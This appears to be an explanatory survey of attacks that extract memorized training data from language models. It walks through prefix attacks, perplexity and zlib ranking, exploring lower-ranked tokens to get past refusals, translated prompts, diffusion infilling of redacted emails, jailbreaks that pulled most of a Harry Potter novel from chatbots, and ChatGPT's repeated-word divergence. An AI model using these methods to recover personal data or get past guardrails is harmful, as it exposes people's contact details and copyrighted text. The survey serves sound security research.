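# Direct extraction and contextual manipulation attacks that recover sensitive training data from language models

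## How language models memorize training data and what guardrails are for

A large language model is a program that generates text. Developers build it by training a neural network on a very large body of writing, including web pages, books, computer code and forum posts. Most of what the network retains is general, such as grammar, facts and the conventions of different kinds of prose. But it also memorizes some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word, sometimes including a person's phone number or the text of a copyrighted novel.

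Getting a model to reproduce such passages is called training data extraction. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave the first large demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that more than 600 were verbatim training text. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses.

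Companies have since added guardrails to their chatbots, meaning any safeguards on a deployed model's behavior. Attackers now use two main families of prompts to recover training data. In direct extraction, the attacker openly asks for the training text, gives the model part of it to continue, or samples outputs in search of it. In contextual manipulation, the attacker disguises the request with a role, pretext, story or staged conversation to get it past the guardrails.

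### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

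Here *p* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the continuation, and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Deliveries go to the", and each word counts as one token. If the model gives "green" a probability of 0.2, then "side" 0.5, then "door" 0.9, the product is 0.09, so it continues with "green side door" about nine times in a hundred. If the training data contained that sentence many times, the three probabilities might rise to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and their product to about 0.85. The mechanism is the same in both cases and only the probabilities differ, so memorized text needs no separate storage compartment in the model.

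Long products shrink fast. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that 50 tokens at 90% each give a probability of only about 0.5%, and 100 tokens about 0.0027%. A long passage comes out regularly only if the model is close to certain at nearly every step. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, they found that a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 had a probability of about 35% of producing the exact continuation, so an attacker would need fewer than three tries on average. (The number of tries matters because programs usually sample from the probabilities. One that always takes the likeliest token, a method called greedy decoding, gives the same answer every time.)

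Training adjusts the network to make the product above as large as possible for the training documents. As Carlini and colleagues observe, the perfect solution to that task would be to memorize which token follows every opening in the training set. A model can memorize a few training documents while doing no better than usual on almost all the others, so its average error barely changes. For years many people in the field assumed that memorization did not happen in practice, because developers trained on huge collections, passed over them only a few times, and got models that predicted their training text hardly better than text they had never seen. For GPT-2, the gap in average error was about 10%.

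### Memorization and extraction

A model memorizes a training text when it stores that specific text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The sign of memorization is an unusually high probability of generating the text. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce memorized text in its output. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Extraction can recover only text that the model has memorized, and it leaves much of that text unrecovered.

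*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* is memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The study compared the probabilities the model gave to passages from the novel with those it gave to passages from a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. By this comparison, the model has memorized 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if small deviations count. The most weakly memorized passages have probabilities around 10⁻²¹. At a thousand queries a second, an attacker would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a good chance of seeing one.

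Some memorized text that a model doesn't produce from one prompt can be recovered with another that raises its probability. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a 6-billion-parameter model the true openings of sequences from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. It did so for 33% of the sequences when the openings were 50 tokens long, and for 65% when they were 450 tokens long. The weights were identical in both tests, so the model had memorized much of the text it failed to produce from the shorter openings.

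The number of passages extracted from a model is a lower bound on the amount it memorized, and is usually well below it. Output can also match training data for reasons other than memorization. A chatbot will repeat a sentence the user has just typed, and any competent model will complete a stock phrase, so a claim of memorization needs a comparison with text the model cannot have seen.

### Which texts models memorize

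Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of memorization. Carlini and colleagues sorted training sequences by how often they occurred, from twice to about 900 times, and found that the extractable share rose steadily with the logarithm of the count. The share also rose with model size, by 19 percentage points for a tenfold increase in parameters. Because the sample was deliberately weighted toward repeated text, that figure shows how fast extraction rises with model size, not how much of an ordinary dataset can be extracted.

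Larger models complete more of their training text mostly because they have memorized it, and only slightly because they are better at guessing. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the text in question completed 40%.

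Repeated text may also be simpler, so observation alone cannot show which of the two causes models to memorize it. To separate the two effects, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into training data at random, from 0 to 256 times each, and trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models memorized text after fewer copies. Memorization depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data, so the same number had a weaker effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. In the smaller models, memorization of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while text that appeared only in the last quarter was memorized better than text spread throughout.

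Model size is a poor predictor of memorization across different model families. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models from six families and again found that memorization rose almost steadily with the logarithm of model size within each family, but the rate differed by up to a hundredfold between families. It was highest, at nearly 10%, in StarCoder, a family trained on computer code. In most of the other families too, code and similarly rigid text made up the largest share of what the models had memorized. Some of these matches may reflect predictable text rather than memorization, because code follows strict patterns and the researchers counted exact matches of only 32 tokens.

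For personal data, the important case is text that occurs only once or twice in the training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, concludes that models seldom memorize rarely duplicated samples. But Chen and colleagues found that models had memorized some rare sequences while failing to memorize some frequent ones, and some of the strings that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 appeared on only one web page, though a page can repeat a string many times. Memorization is also uneven across books. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely.

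### Base models, aligned models and guardrails

Training leaves memorized text in a model's weights, and this is easiest to observe in a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given the first lines of a news article, it writes more of the article. Companies that offer chatbots train the base model further, on examples of instructions with good answers and on human judgments of its replies, until it behaves like an assistant and refuses some requests. The result is called an aligned model.

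This further training changes which text the model is likely to produce in a conversation, but it does not delete the memorized text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried existing extraction methods on the model then behind ChatGPT, and it looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model. They then found a prompt that made it stop responding like an assistant and generate free text, and it emitted training data 150 times as often as it normally did.

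A deployed chatbot usually has other guardrails around the aligned model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists similar measures in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A request meets them in this order:

1. An input filter, often a separate classifier, checks the user's message and can block it before the model receives it.
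2. A system instruction, also called a system prompt, is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message. It might tell the model not to give out personal details. The model processes it in the same stream of tokens as the message itself.
3. Refusal training acts inside the model. It makes a refusal the likely reply to requests that resemble those the developer trained against.
4. An output filter checks the reply and can withhold it or cut it short, for instance when it matches a protected text.

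Input filters and refusal training depend heavily on how a request looks, which contextual manipulation changes. System instructions are vulnerable too, because the model has to judge whether they cover the request. An output filter has an advantage because a pretext in the question does not by itself change a phone number in the answer. However, NIST warns that attackers can also target the filters, and that a filter may fail on the same cases as the model it monitors.

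### The two conditions for recovery

An attack recovers training data only if the model has memorized the text and the system allows it in the output. A prompt can affect whether the system outputs memorized text, but it cannot make the model memorize text, because prompting does not change the model's weights.

A model outputs memorized text only if the prompt makes the stored passage a probable continuation and no guardrail blocks it. Direct extraction mainly tries to make the passage probable, for example by supplying its opening words. Contextual manipulation mainly tries to get past the guardrails. Many attacks on commercial chatbots need to do both.

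In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial systems, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the book on a plain request and eventually output 76.8% and 70.3% of it near-verbatim, with only small differences from the original. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but output 95.8% after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat guardrails. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak and output 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter.

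The researchers used different settings for each system, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. But the Claude result shows that a model can refuse to reproduce a novel and still have memorized nearly all of it. The GPT-4.1 result is harder to interpret, because a failed extraction looks the same whether guardrails blocked the rest of the novel or the model had memorized little more of it.

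A successful jailbreak does not always extract training data. For example, a user might invent a pretext to get a private person's phone number from a chatbot. If the model has not memorized the number, it can still make up one with the right number of digits. The guardrails have then failed, but no training data has leaked. NIST notes that models may also attach a real detail to the wrong person.

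### What the attacker can do and already knows

Most users have only query access, meaning they can send prompts and read replies. Ahmed and colleagues worked under this limit. Some services also return token probabilities, and Carlini and colleagues assumed this access in their attack on GPT-2. An attacker with probabilities can apply the product formula to a suspected passage instead of waiting for the model to output it, and can sort thousands of outputs by how suspiciously likely they are.

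Fine-tuning access gives an attacker even more power. The attacker trains the model a little further on chosen examples, either through the developer's paid service or on downloaded weights, and can train the refusals away. Cooper recounts an experiment in which the researcher Javi Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from the altered model, which was no longer the one ordinary users talk to. Fine-tuning is also an exception to the rule that an attacker cannot create a memory, because it changes the weights. A fair test therefore counts only text from the developer's earlier training. An attacker with downloaded weights can also bypass the operator's filters and system instruction.

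The attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as access. Nasr and colleagues call a text extractable if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that produces it, and discoverable if the model produces it when given its true opening. A developer auditing its own model can use true openings, but an outsider looking for secrets generally cannot. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, attackers who already had most of a biography could infer the missing details with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies in the training data, in some tests by choosing from a list of candidates. Accuracy dropped sharply when they had only the name. The most successful attacks on personal data therefore tend to require an attacker who already knows a good deal about the victim.

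### Other things a chatbot can leak

The word "extraction" refers to several different attacks. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between recovering training data, copying a model's abilities by training a rival model on its answers, and stealing prompts.

Prompt stealing is the attack most easily confused with training data extraction, because both make a chatbot print text that its operator wanted to keep private. But the operator's software adds the system prompt to the model's input at the start of each conversation, so the model can copy it without having memorized it in its weights. NIST cites work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of such prompts for certain models and datasets. Documents that a chatbot retrieves from a company database or a web search are also in its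 input and can leak in the same way. Repetition in the training data and model size, which govern memorization, don't directly affect whether such text is in the input, and an operator can stop a document from leaking this way by removing it from the system.

Stored conversations can be either supplied text or training data. If a service feeds a user's earlier chats back to the model as notes, a leak of those notes is a leak of supplied text. If the developer trains a later model on the same chats, they become training data, and deleting them from the database does not remove them from that model.

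## Direct extraction with known openings and plain requests

The first large extraction attack needed no knowledge of the training data. Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, then picked out the ones the model assigned unusually high probabilities. Most later attacks start from something the attacker already knows, such as the opening of a document, the title of a book or a person's name.

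### Sampling and ranking outputs from GPT-2

The GPT-2 attack had three steps:

1. Generate. The researchers produced 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, in three batches. For one batch they gave GPT-2 nothing to continue. For another they made its first few choices more random, so that the samples would begin in more varied ways. For the third they supplied a few words from pages in a separate web crawl.
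2. Rank. They sorted each batch in six different ways, each meant to bring memorized text to the top. From the top 1,000 samples in each of the 18 rankings they chose 100, skipping near-duplicates.
3. Check. They searched the web for exact matches to the 1,800 candidates. OpenAI, which had never released the training data, then compared all the candidates with it. The final count was 604 memorized passages, or about a third of the candidates.

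The simplest of the six rankings used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Memorized text should have a low perplexity, but so does other text that is easy to predict. For example, GPT-2 gave high probabilities to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order and to short phrases repeated many times. When it generated text without a prompt, only 9 of the 100 candidates chosen by perplexity were memorized.

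The attacker therefore needs a second opinion on how predictable the text is. One of the rankings used zlib, a common compression program that shortens text by finding repeated strings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity})}{\text{size after zlib compression}}$$

A page that repeats one phrase has a low perplexity, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so its score is not unusually low. A long string of random characters barely compresses, so if GPT-2 predicts it almost perfectly, its score is very low, and the most likely explanation is that GPT-2 saw the string in training. Ranking by this score raised the number of memorized passages from 9 in 100 to 59. For the samples that began with words from the web, it raised the number from 39 to 67, the best result of the 18 rankings.

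A second language model can serve the same purpose. Carlini and colleagues used two smaller versions of GPT-2, which had learned the same grammar and stock phrases but had less capacity to memorize rare text. They suspected memorization when the large model predicted a passage far better than a small one did. These rankings found fewer memorized passages than zlib did, but they found rarer material. The two small models found 13 and 10 random-looking strings, such as unique identifiers, while zlib found one. An attacker looking for secrets might therefore prefer a small model to zlib, despite its lower overall success rate.

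For one of the two remaining rankings, the researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity on the text before and after changing it to lower case. For the other, they looked for a single well-predicted stretch inside an otherwise ordinary sample. Nasr and colleagues later found that a likelihood ratio from this earlier work still separated memorized text from invented text with high precision.

The 604 passages were far from all that GPT-2 had memorized, since the researchers inspected only 1,800 of their 600,000 samples. Recovery also depended heavily on the preceding text. The researchers found 273 memorized passages by prompting GPT-2 with words from the web. None of these came out reliably when they supplied the same words again, but nearly all did when they supplied everything that preceded the memorized part.

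### The prefix attack

A prefix attack supplies that preceding text deliberately. The attacker gives the model a *k*-token opening from a training document, and the model generates the most likely token at each step. If the output exactly matches the document's continuation, that continuation is extractable with *k* tokens of context. In the earlier example, the attacker would supply "Deliveries go to the" and check for "green side door".

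Carlini and colleagues used this test in their 2022 study of how memorization scales, usually checking a continuation of 50 tokens. The test can miss training text because two documents may share an opening and then diverge. The model produced the expected continuation for 15.8% of sequences that occurred 100 times. When the researchers searched the whole training set for each output, they found 32.6% of the outputs.

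The yield rises with the logarithm of the opening's length, the model's size, and the number of copies. A longer opening helps because it rules out other continuations. Thousands of files might begin with the same 50 tokens of a software license, but an opening that extends into a particular programmer's code might match only one of them.

The 33% and 65% given earlier for short and long openings came from a sample weighted toward repeated text. The rates were much lower in a random sample of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and code. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, a model with 6 billion parameters correctly completed the last 50 tokens about 7% of the time, and a model with 125 million parameters did so 4% of the time. The rate was 2% for the largest GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, presumably because some of the text was predictable. Carlini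 and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2.

The effect of repetition also depends on model size. The GPT-2 training data included one web page that listed certain Reddit links, some of them dozens or hundreds of times. When the researchers prompted the models with the opening shared by all the links and sampled 10,000 continuations, the largest GPT-2 produced every link that occurred at least 33 times. The medium version produced about half of these links, and the smallest produced none. Removing duplicate pages would not have removed the repetition, because all the copies were on a single page.

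No one can predict the yield for an unfamiliar model from these trends. Meta trained its OPT models on a collection that overlapped with the Pile but had fewer duplicates. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter model mentioned above. The researchers could not tell whether the cleaner data had prevented memorization or OPT had memorized different text.

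### Why chatbots rarely continue the text

Given the start of a news article, an aligned chatbot usually summarizes it, comments on it or asks what the user wants, whereas a base model would continue it. The chat software puts markers around the user's message, and the model has learned to follow them with an assistant's reply. This makes the true continuation unlikely, even if the model has memorized it and would not refuse to reproduce it.

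Alignment may change the probabilities of only the first few tokens. If a base model gives the first token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.9 and each later token 0.99, it will produce the whole continuation about 55% of the time. If alignment lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the others alone, the chance falls to about 0.06%, even though the rest of the passage is as well memorized as before. This is one reason a failed prefix attack on a chatbot is poor evidence that the model no longer has the text memorized, as Nasr and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

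Refusal training adds another obstacle when the passage looks private or copyrighted, but its effect on prefix attacks is hard to measure. In *Exploiting the Shadows*, Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025) tried to recover the phone numbers of 500 people from a public archive of Enron emails by giving models about 150 tokens of the original text before each number. The base version of Llama 3 8B produced 0.7% of the numbers and the aligned version 0.8%, while both versions of Llama 2 7B produced 0.6%. They report that aligned models leak less than base models in this test, and suggest that the aligned ones refuse or have forgotten some of the data. But these figures show almost no difference, and three or four successes per model are too few to show whether alignment helped.

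### Asking for a named text or a person's details

Someone who doesn't know how a document begins can ask for the document by name. A title can work as a short prefix if it often appears next to the text, as it does with famous poems, speeches and licenses. Carlini and colleagues found a harmless example in GPT-2, which correctly continued pi for 25 digits when given only the first digits, and for 799 when the prompt also named the number.

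Extraction of copyrighted books also depends on how the developer has trained the model to respond. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial systems on the first Harry Potter novel, and only two continued the text in response to a plain request.

Asking for a private person's details works much less well. Using only the names of the 500 people in the Enron test, Zhou and colleagues recovered one phone number (0.2%) from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model trained on the Pile. Adding the person's email address raised the rate to 1.2%, and supplying the true preceding text raised it to 10.2%. The model learned which tokens follow which, and in the original emails a number may have followed a signature, a job title or a street address. A question about the person reproduces little of that text.

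Email addresses are easier to obtain this way, partly because they are easier to guess. Zhou and colleagues also asked a commercial model for contact details that they had collected from public websites. The normal reply gave the right email address for 1.5% of people when the prompt included information such as their employer. A more elaborate attack raised this to 36.3%. But many organizations build addresses from a person's name and their own domain, so a model could often work out the address without having memorized it. The same attack reached only 2.2% for phone numbers, which can't be worked out this way.

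### Looking past the likeliest token

That more elaborate attack uses information that an ordinary reply does not show. When a chatbot refuses a request, the most likely first token is probably the start of an apology, but a less likely token may be the start of the requested answer. An attacker can see these alternatives if the service returns token probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues extended many of these lower-ranked tokens by a few words each. Their software discarded the branches that turned into refusals and completed the most promising of the rest. The method worked best on private details in documents that the researchers had placed in the model's input. An aligned version of Llama 3 8B revealed a person's complete details in 0.8% of cases when they tried several wordings of the request, and in 53.3% when they explored lower-ranked tokens. The model certainly had access to these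 details, because they were in its input rather than its training data. The experiment therefore shows how much information can be recovered from a model that would otherwise refuse.

The gains were smaller for training data. In GPT-J, the recovery rate for Enron phone numbers rose from 10.2% to 15.6% with true openings and from 0.2% to 2.8% with names alone. In the aligned Llama 3, it rose from 0.8% to 1.8% with true openings and stayed at 0.4% with names alone. Even when exploring more tokens gets past a refusal, it can't recover a number the model never memorized.

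It also creates more chances to be right by luck. Zhou and colleagues point out that a single guess at the last four digits of a phone number has a one in 10,000 chance of success, well below the rates they observed. That comparison is fair only if the attacker must settle on very few answers. An attacker who kept 500 different guesses would include the right four digits 5% of the time, without knowing which guess was right.

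### Combining openings, model sizes and checkpoints

An attacker can also repeat the prefix attack under different conditions. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) studied this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of base models. Their developers published the training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

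On average, longer openings, larger models and later checkpoints recovered more text, as in the scaling study. But weaker setups sometimes recovered passages that stronger ones missed. This is likely when a passage is borderline extractable. If the correct token is only slightly more probable than the next most probable one, a small change in the prompt or the weights can reverse their order, and one wrong token prevents an exact match.

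More and colleagues therefore counted a passage as recovered if any of the attacks produced it. Using several versions of the opening recovered over 20% more text than using one. Combining checkpoints recovered more than 1.5 times as much as any single checkpoint, and combining all the sources of variation recovered up to twice as much as a conventional attack. The gains shrank as the researchers added more variations. Removing or hiding even a few tokens from the interior of an opening sharply reduced recovery.

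The researchers then tested 2,000 pieces of personal data from the Pile, giving the models the text that came before each one. The best single model reproduced 22.2% of them within 100 tokens. Combining models of different sizes raised this to 31.0%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33.1%. Companies often offer several sizes of a model and update them regularly, so an attacker who can't extract a detail from one version may be able to get it from another.

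Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the yield of every attack, but the combined attack still recovered about as much from the deduplicated models as the best single attack did from the ordinary ones.

These figures are closer to what an audit would find than to what a real attacker could steal, because More and colleagues had the training data and could recognize a correct answer. An attacker who got four different phone numbers from four checkpoints would have to find out which was real, and the researchers acknowledge that checking might not be worth the effort. They also tested only base models, so their results don't show how often rewording would get an aligned chatbot to continue a document.

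### Prompts in another language

The openings described so far were all in the language of the original document. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether translated openings also work. They collected English web passages from the Pile that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. They used Google's Gemma 3 to translate the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then gave seven models 200 tokens of context. An attack counted as a success only if the model produced the personal detail exactly.

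Three of the models, GPT-J and two versions of GPT-Neo, were trained mainly on English, and their training data was known to include the Pile. The other four, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, were multilingual, and their developers had not disclosed whether the training data included the Pile.

The table shows the share of details that each model produced from the English prompts. The range after each share shows how many details the translated prompts recovered, as a percentage of the number recovered in English, from the worst of the four languages to the best.

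| Model | Emails: English | Emails: translated | Handles: English | Handles: translated | Phones: English | Phones: translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6% | 43–48% | 3.8% | 63–76% | 5.4% | 4–23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 56–59% | 6.1% | 71–91% | 12.9% | 14–29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.2% | 49–60% | 5.2% | 64–84% | 6.6% | 4–22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 59–69% | 6.6% | 61–81% | 9.5% | 4–21% |
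| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5.7% | 13–16% | 5.6% | 29–45% | 4.6% | 1–2% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9.4% | 12–16% | 7.7% | 23–38% | 8.5% | 0.4–2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 15.5% | 15–17% | 11.3% | 33–44% | 16.5% | 1–4% |

English prompts recovered the most data from every model. Translating the prompts reduced recovery much less in the multilingual models than in the English-centered ones, and model size does not explain the difference. GPT-J leaked over twice as many email addresses as Qwen2.5 7B when prompted in English, but about half as many as Qwen2.5 7B when prompted in other languages.

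Nazare and colleagues write that handles leak at far higher rates than emails, and emails at higher rates than phone numbers. For the English prompts, the raw counts follow that order in six of the seven models, but the dataset contained three times as many handles as phone numbers. As a share of the items tested, phone numbers had the highest English rate in five of the seven models and handles in none, though handles were the most likely to still leak when the prompts were translated.

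The models may have guessed some of the handles and email addresses, since these often resemble the person's name, which remains in the translated passage. Phone numbers are a cleaner test, and the models recovered them from translated prompts much less often. Even so, Llama 3.2 3B produced between 103 and 111 correct phone numbers from the French, Italian and Spanish prompts, too many to be lucky guesses at random digits. The researchers also searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type and found no copies, so the models had probably not seen the translations in training. The German prompts yielded unusually few correct phone numbers, mostly because the models seldom wrote any phone number in response.

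Rewording a passage reduced recovery more than translating it did. Other models paraphrased the passages, keeping the general meaning but changing the words, sentence structure and the order in which people and things appeared. English paraphrases recovered only a quarter to a third as many handles and emails as the original passages did, and paraphrases in the other languages recovered about a tenth as many.

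A faithful translation changes nearly every word but keeps the names, the layout and the order of the details. To see how the multilingual models processed these cues, Nazare and colleagues compared the models' internal activations just before the point where the personal detail should appear. For handles and emails, faithful translations produced activations closer to those of the original than English paraphrases did, especially in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average similarity to the original for email passages was about 0.68 for translations into French, Italian and Spanish, 0.55 for English paraphrases and 0.42 for paraphrases in other languages. A similarity of 1 would mean that the activations pointed in exactly the same direction.

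This suggests that a multilingual model can represent a translated passage much as it represents the original, and that the similarity depends on the particular details and their order, not just the topic. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether recovery changed. The advantage of translation also seems limited to multilingual models. The English-centered models kept at most 17% of their email leaks under translation, less than English paraphrases typically preserved.

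Translation has no obvious benefit for an attacker who has the original English text, unless the guardrails are weaker in the other language. It matters more to someone who has only a translated copy, and to a developer who has tested for leaks only in English.

### Diffusion language models

A prefix is the natural prompt for a model that generates text from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a text in which some or all of the tokens are hidden, and fill in the gaps over a series of steps, often several tokens at a time. They can use the text on both sides of a gap, so an attacker can supply any part of a document and prompt the model for the rest.

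Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extended the definition of extraction to any pattern of hidden tokens. They also proved that, for a fixed order of filling, splitting the process into smaller steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that correct context never makes the right token less likely. For example, suppose two adjacent tokens are hidden and the true text is "north gate". If the model fills in both at once and gives each correct token a probability of 0.6, it gets both right 36% of the time. If it fills in "north" first, that word may raise the probability of "gate" to 0.95, and the chance of getting both right becomes 57%. The smallest possible step is one token at a time, which is how ordinary language models generate text.

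The effect was large in LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model that the researchers fine-tuned on the Enron emails. They gave it the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses, and counted an address as extractable if the model had at least an even chance of producing it within 10,000 tries. Nine addresses were extractable when the model filled in the whole answer in one step, compared with 179 when it filled in one token per step.

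Diffusion models still leaked less than ordinary ones when the prompt was a prefix. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data with the same settings, then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. By the same standard, 16 addresses were extractable from the diffusion model and 213 from the ordinary one. One possible reason is that diffusion training hides tokens at random, so the model gets less practice continuing long unbroken passages.

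A prefix is also a poor way to attack a diffusion model, according to Wang and Asokan (2026) in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on 10,000 sequences from the Pile, then gave it half of the tokens in 100-token snippets. When they revealed the first half, the model filled in the rest exactly for 0.18% of the snippets. When they split the revealed tokens between the two ends, the rate rose to 0.41%. In a separate test on email addresses from the Enron archive, the same change raised recovery from about 2% to 6%.

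The method is most dangerous when only the sensitive details are missing. Wang and Asokan considered an attacker who obtains a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps because a court ordered its release, and asks the model to fill in the redactions. After fine-tuning on the emails, LLaDA-8B restored 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly. Before fine-tuning, it restored only 1.4% and 0.3%, so nearly all of these answers came from the fine-tuning data. However, the model was trained on those emails five times, and the rates could be much lower for text used only in its original training.

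Ordinary language models can exploit a redacted document too. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. It recovered about 50% when Wang and Asokan had it generate 16 candidates for each gap and chose the one that best fitted the following text.

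## Prompts that push a chatbot back into raw text prediction

A chatbot usually answers a prompt instead of continuing it, so an attacker who wants training data first has to make it stop behaving like an assistant. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly had this effect, which they called divergence. In the text that followed, they found thousands of passages copied from the web.

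### Why ChatGPT first looked private

The researchers began with an attack that doesn't require the true opening of a memorized passage. They gave base models random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, let them continue, and counted the output tokens that fell within runs of at least 50 tokens matching known web text. Most models generated a billion tokens each, which contained between about 39,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences from that text. GPT-2 produced about 166,000, although Carlini and colleagues had confirmed only about 600 memorized passages from the same model. The two counts use different units, but much of the gap arose because earlier attacks had produced a great deal of training text that nobody could verify at scale.

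ChatGPT, in the version OpenAI called GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave a very different result. When the researchers asked it to write out a snippet and carry on, it might copy the snippet and then greet the user. Of 50 million tokens it generated, only 0.02% matched web text. A sister model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, follows instructions but does not use a conversational format, and its rate was 0.85%. (The smallest OPT model scored 0.031%, so the fiftyfold gap between ChatGPT and earlier models applies only to the leakiest of them.)

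The low rate could mean either that ChatGPT had memorized very little or that it had memorized a lot and alignment kept the text out of its answers.

### Divergence

When asked to repeat a word forever, ChatGPT typically did so several hundred times and then began to write something else. Most of the new text was nonsense, but some of it was training data. ChatGPT emitted training data at about 150 times the rate it had with the Wikipedia snippets, and at three times the Instruct model's rate.

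The queries cost $200. Nasr and colleagues initially reported over 10,000 distinct memorized passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, reports 27,171. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included poems, passages from novels, computer code, and the contact details of dozens of people.

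An attacker has little control over which text the model outputs. The most productive words yielded over 100 times as many memorized passages as the least productive. Some words rarely caused divergence, while others caused it but mostly produced text that was not memorized. No choice of word let the researchers request a particular document.

### Matching the output against the web

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute. They merged four large public collections of training text, including the Pile, into a nine-terabyte corpus.

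To search the corpus, they used a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what starts there. A program finds a passage by checking whether it belongs before or after the middle of the list, discarding the other half, and repeating with the half that remains. For a list of nine trillion entries, this takes only about 43 steps. The whole evaluation, including building the index, took three weeks on one large machine.

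The researchers set the threshold at 50 tokens to rule out coincidental matches. They compared the training collections with news articles written later and found no shared sequence longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to be safe and also excluded repetitive strings and lists of numbers.

This method misses a lot of training text. The researchers searched Google for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their corpus. The web searches allowed nearly exact matches, so gaps in the corpus don't account for all of the difference.

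### Estimating the total

Over 93% of the memorized passages appeared only once in ChatGPT's output, which suggests that a bigger budget would have produced many more. To estimate how many, the researchers used Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing that predicts how often new items will appear from how often each item has appeared so far. In its simplest form, the chance that the next find will be new is

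$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of finds so far and *N*₁ is the number of items found exactly once. If an attacker has made 1,000 finds and 800 of them were passages that turned up only once, the next find has about an 80% chance of being new. Repeating the calculation for each further find gives an estimate of the total.

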